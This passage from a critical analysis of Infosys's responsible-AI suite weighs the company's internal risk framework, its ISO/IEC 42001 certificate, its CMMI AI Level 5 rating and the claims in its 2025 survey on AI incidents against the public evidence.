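The closest thing to an explanation is in *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), a survey by Infosys's research arm, the Infosys Knowledge Institute. The Institute writes that Infosys's Responsible AI Office built AI3S, which it calls an "automated enterprise AI management system". That description is generous, since the AI3S catalogue is mostly consulting, and building the system doesn't show that Infosys uses it.

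### The rules Infosys applies to itself

Infosys gave its fullest public account of its internal framework in the Hiroshima Process report it published through the OECD in January 2026. In it, Infosys answers a standard list of questions about its own practices. The OECD notes that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Infosys advertises that it was the first Indian organization to take part.

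Infosys sorts AI systems into four risk levels, much like those in the EU's AI Act. It prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk to safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems must meet strict conditions before launch, limited-risk systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems face the fewest rules. Infosys gives no examples, so an outsider can't tell where it would put a tool that ranks job applicants, for instance.

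Every AI project must go through an impact and risk assessment that includes privacy and copyright checks. Before launch, testers attack the system by hand and with automated tools, and the team must deal with what they find. Infosys says that after launch it continues with audits, bias checks and tests for drift (changes in the data or the model that make earlier results unreliable). The Responsible AI Office keeps central records of incidents, looks for their root causes and tracks each incident until it is closed.

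These rules are sensible, but Infosys reports no results from them, such as how many projects it has assessed or stopped, or how many incidents it has recorded. It shares the results of risk evaluations only as client contracts allow, and reports incidents publicly only when a law or contract requires it.

Some secrecy is normal for a contractor because its clients often own the systems, but that doesn't explain Infosys's silence about its own systems. When asked whether it publishes documents on what its AI can and cannot do, Infosys pointed to internal portals and websites that developers can open if their role permits. It could publish a yearly count of incidents without naming clients.

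### How the internal rules match the suite

Infosys names the toolkit in its answers to the OECD but never mentions AI3S, so most of the links in this table are inferences from similar descriptions.

| Internal practice | Closest part of the suite | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Looking out for new risks and incidents | Scan: Watchtower | Inferred |
| Risk levels and mandatory assessments | Scan: Maturity and Risk Assessments | Inferred |
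| Tracking the status of all AI projects | Scan: Control Center | Partly stated: the Institute says Scan does this, but doesn't name the Control Center |
| Attacking systems before launch | Shield: AI Model Security and the toolkit | Inferred |
| Building in fairness, privacy and human oversight | Shield: the toolkit | Stated in the OECD report |
| Policies, training and governance reviews | Steer: Practice Setup | Inferred |
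| Incident records and root-cause analysis | Steer: AI Crisis Management | Inferred |
| Certified AI management system | The suite as a whole | Stated in May 2024 |

The inferred links are plausible because the same Office sets the internal rules and supports the suite. But almost any large company's AI rules would include assessments, testing and incident records, so the table would look much the same if Infosys used none of its own products. The toolkit is the only individual product that Infosys clearly says it uses.

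### The ISO certificate

TÜV India certified Infosys to ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2024. This is better evidence than the OECD report because an outsider did the checking. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which ISO says includes assessing risks, protecting data and regularly reviewing how the organization governs AI.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate covers this process, not the safety of any particular AI system. Infosys blurred this distinction in the press release announcing the certificate by calling the certified management system "a part of" the Responsible AI Suite, which could lead a buyer to think that TÜV India had approved the suite. The release mentions no test of the guardrails or any other product. Infosys may only have meant that it helps clients set up similar systems, which would be a fair description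 of Steer. Infosys didn't say which offices or business units the certificate covers, so a client should ask to see it.

The audit also took place before ISO had specific requirements for firms that audit AI management systems. ISO (2025) published them in July 2025, 14 months after Infosys announced its certificate. Until then, auditors had only the general rules for certifying management systems. Infosys says that outside auditors return periodically, so later audits may have followed the newer requirements.

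In its answers to the OECD, Infosys mentions the standard more than a dozen times, sometimes alongside the AI Act. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act says the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires. A client that has to comply with the Act would need to do more than copy Infosys's certified system.

### The CMMI rating

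On 25 November 2026, Infosys (2026) announced that it was the first organization in the world to reach Level 5, the highest level of CMMI AI Maturity. CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) is a framework for rating how well organizations run their processes. The CMMI Institute, part of the IT governance association ISACA, manages the framework.

*Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a licensed firm called Benchmarked sampled more than 1,000 projects in software engineering and service delivery for the appraisal. The firm assessed whether Infosys governed its use of AI consistently and whether AI brought measurable business results. No other public evidence about Infosys's AI governance comes from an outside review of so many projects.

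The appraisal's scope also matters. ISACA's *CMMI Institute launches new AI Maturity AIM model* lists eight domains in the AI version of CMMI: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and virtual collaboration. Lagonsin doesn't say which of them the appraisal covered, but the CMMI Institute's *Infosys Drives Global AI Innovation, Quality and Governance with CMMI AIM* (2026), a June case study, lists a 2026 Level 5 appraisal that covers only development, security and data.

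If this is the rating that Infosys announced in November, the appraisal left out safety, the domain concerned with making harm from AI less likely and less severe. That would be a serious omission for a company selling responsible AI. The appraisal may still have covered some of the subject, since the eight practice areas Infosys chose, out of 31 in the full model, included governance and risk management. The scope could also have changed after June, because the case study elsewhere describes Infosys as still preparing for its 2026 appraisal.

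Infosys helped shape the framework that it later scored well on. In June, Infosys (2026) announced it had completed a pilot assessment, and Dinesh Rao said the company had contributed to the "content and assessment method". The other two organizations assessed in the pilot were IBM Consulting and Government Technical Services Corporation, according to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*. Benchmarked was also involved, as one of three firms that together led or served on appraisals, gave training and contributed expertise.

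None of this is improper, since new standards need pilots. More than 25 experts worked on the AI content, and 100 companies commented. But being first is a modest achievement, because the framework had formally launched only five months earlier and Infosys had a head start.

The published results are mostly about productivity. In the case study, Infosys's testing teams beat their productivity target by more than 22 percent, and a healthcare client halved the time it took to resolve support tickets. In November, Infosys said the appraisal had confirmed "statistically validated gains", such as faster releases and lower costs. It did not report any fall in privacy breaches or biased decisions.

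Infosys has earned Level 5 ratings under CMMI and its predecessor since 1999, so it is easy to believe that it runs disciplined projects. This should reassure a client who hires Infosys to build software with AI, but it is much less relevant to whether a guardrail will catch a leaked account number.

### The 2025 survey

Infosys also uses research to promote the suite. In March and April 2025, the Infosys Knowledge Institute surveyed 1,502 senior executives in seven countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It found that 95 percent had experienced at least one AI incident in the previous two years.

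The Institute recommended four steps, including building guardrails into a platform and setting up a "proactive" responsible-AI office. Under the last step it described Scan, Shield and Steer, with links to Infosys's product pages. Syed Ahmed and Mandanna Appanderanda Nanaiah of the Responsible AI Office, who promote the suite, also contributed to the research that recommends it.

The 95 percent figure depends on a broad definition of an incident. For example, 30 percent of the executives reported a "lack of explainability", which is a property of a model and not really an incident. The damage ratings are also hard to reconcile with the losses. Among executives who rated the damage, 39 percent chose one of the top two points on a seven-point scale, where the highest point was a threat to the company's existence. Yet the average company lost about $800,000 over two years, less than 0.1 percent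 of one year's revenue for even the smallest company surveyed. Legal and reputational costs, which the survey didn't measure, may explain part of the gap.

The Institute then scored the companies against Infosys's own benchmark, RAISE BAR (Responsible AI Standards Evaluation: Benchmark and Readiness), which covers trust, risk mitigation, data and AI governance, and sustainability.

| Group | Share of companies | Incident cost per AI initiative | Average severity score | Responsible AI as a share of AI spending |
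|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2% | $10,700 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Followers | 15% | $17,600 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Beginners | 83% | $17,600 | 4.7 | 25% |

A fourth group, the laggards, had only nine companies.

Infosys decided how hard the benchmark would be. For instance, a company needs at least five of seven safety measures to do well on one question, and only 4 percent had that many. A company with excellent safeguards could also miss the top group by doing too little about its AI's energy use. The finding that only 2 percent are leaders therefore depends as much on the benchmark as on the companies, and it suits Infosys, which sells help with reaching the standard.

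The Institute's most useful figure for selling the suite is that leaders had 39 percent lower losses ($10,700 versus $17,600), but the comparison has several problems.

The first is the size of the leader group, which had only 25 companies. The cost comparison appears to use just 1,029 of the 1,502 responses, so the leaders' average may come from even fewer than 25. One or two expensive incidents could change that average a lot.

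Followers also met about three-quarters of the standards, yet their costs were the same as the beginners'. If the controls cut losses, followers should probably have done at least somewhat better than beginners. The severity scores are more encouraging because followers, a group of more than 200, did almost as well as leaders.

The cost is also an average per AI initiative, although the Institute calls it "financial losses" in its summary. If two companies each lose $1 million, the one with 100 AI initiatives has a 40 percent lower cost per initiative than the one with 60. This could be happening in the survey, because the Institute found that a company's score was correlated with its number of initiatives.

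Even if the difference is real, the controls may not have caused it. Leaders may be better-run companies, or may use AI for less risky work. The Institute itself looks for other explanations when a result is unwelcome. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16 percent higher losses than those with smaller teams, which the Institute attributes to their running more projects and detecting more problems. That explanation is reasonable, but the Institute should have been equally cautious about the 39 percent figure.

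The appendix answers some of these objections. The Institute says it usually asked questions with objective answers, to stop executives from flattering their own companies. This helps, though nobody checked the answers. In the appendix, the Institute also claims only correlations, which it says "can be explained in several ways", but the summary says that leaders "can expect" 39 percent lower losses. The appendix gives no margin of error for the 25 leaders, does not discuss Infosys's interest in the result, and does not list financial losses among the things that correlated with the benchmark scores.

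Taken at face value, the survey's numbers are weak financial support for spending more on responsible AI. Direct losses from incidents came to about 8 percent of AI spending, so cutting them by 39 percent would save about 3 percent of that spending. Companies already spend 25 percent of their AI budgets on responsible AI. This may well prevent fines, scandals and much larger losses, but the survey can't show that because it has almost no companies without responsible AI controls for comparison.

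### Endorsements and outside opinion

Meta and officials from India and Britain endorsed the toolkit when Infosys released it in February 2025. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's IT ministry, said it would help make AI models more secure, private and fair, especially for startups, as Gülen reported. His statement was a prediction made at launch, as was Phil Fersht's comment on the suite a year earlier.

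The endorsers also had reasons to welcome free software regardless of its error rates. Singh heads the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI in India, and later wrote the main article for the January 2026 issue of Infosys's Market Scan Report. Meta was a prominent supporter of open-source AI. Britain and India later had a joint programme, for which Infosys wrote the Starter Pack. The endorsements show that Infosys has good connections, which may matter to some clients, but they are not technical reviews.

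Infosys's memberships deserve similar caution. Gülen lists NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Taking part in such groups can keep Infosys's staff well informed, but it doesn't mean the groups have examined what Infosys sells.

In its answers to the OECD, Infosys says that leading research analysts constantly assess its practices, but it doesn't name the analysts or describe their findings. Detailed independent assessments and published criticism of the suite are hard to find, probably because only clients see the consulting work, often under confidential contracts. A prospective client could ask Infosys to name two or three companies that have used the same offering for at least a year, and then ask those companies what went wrong.
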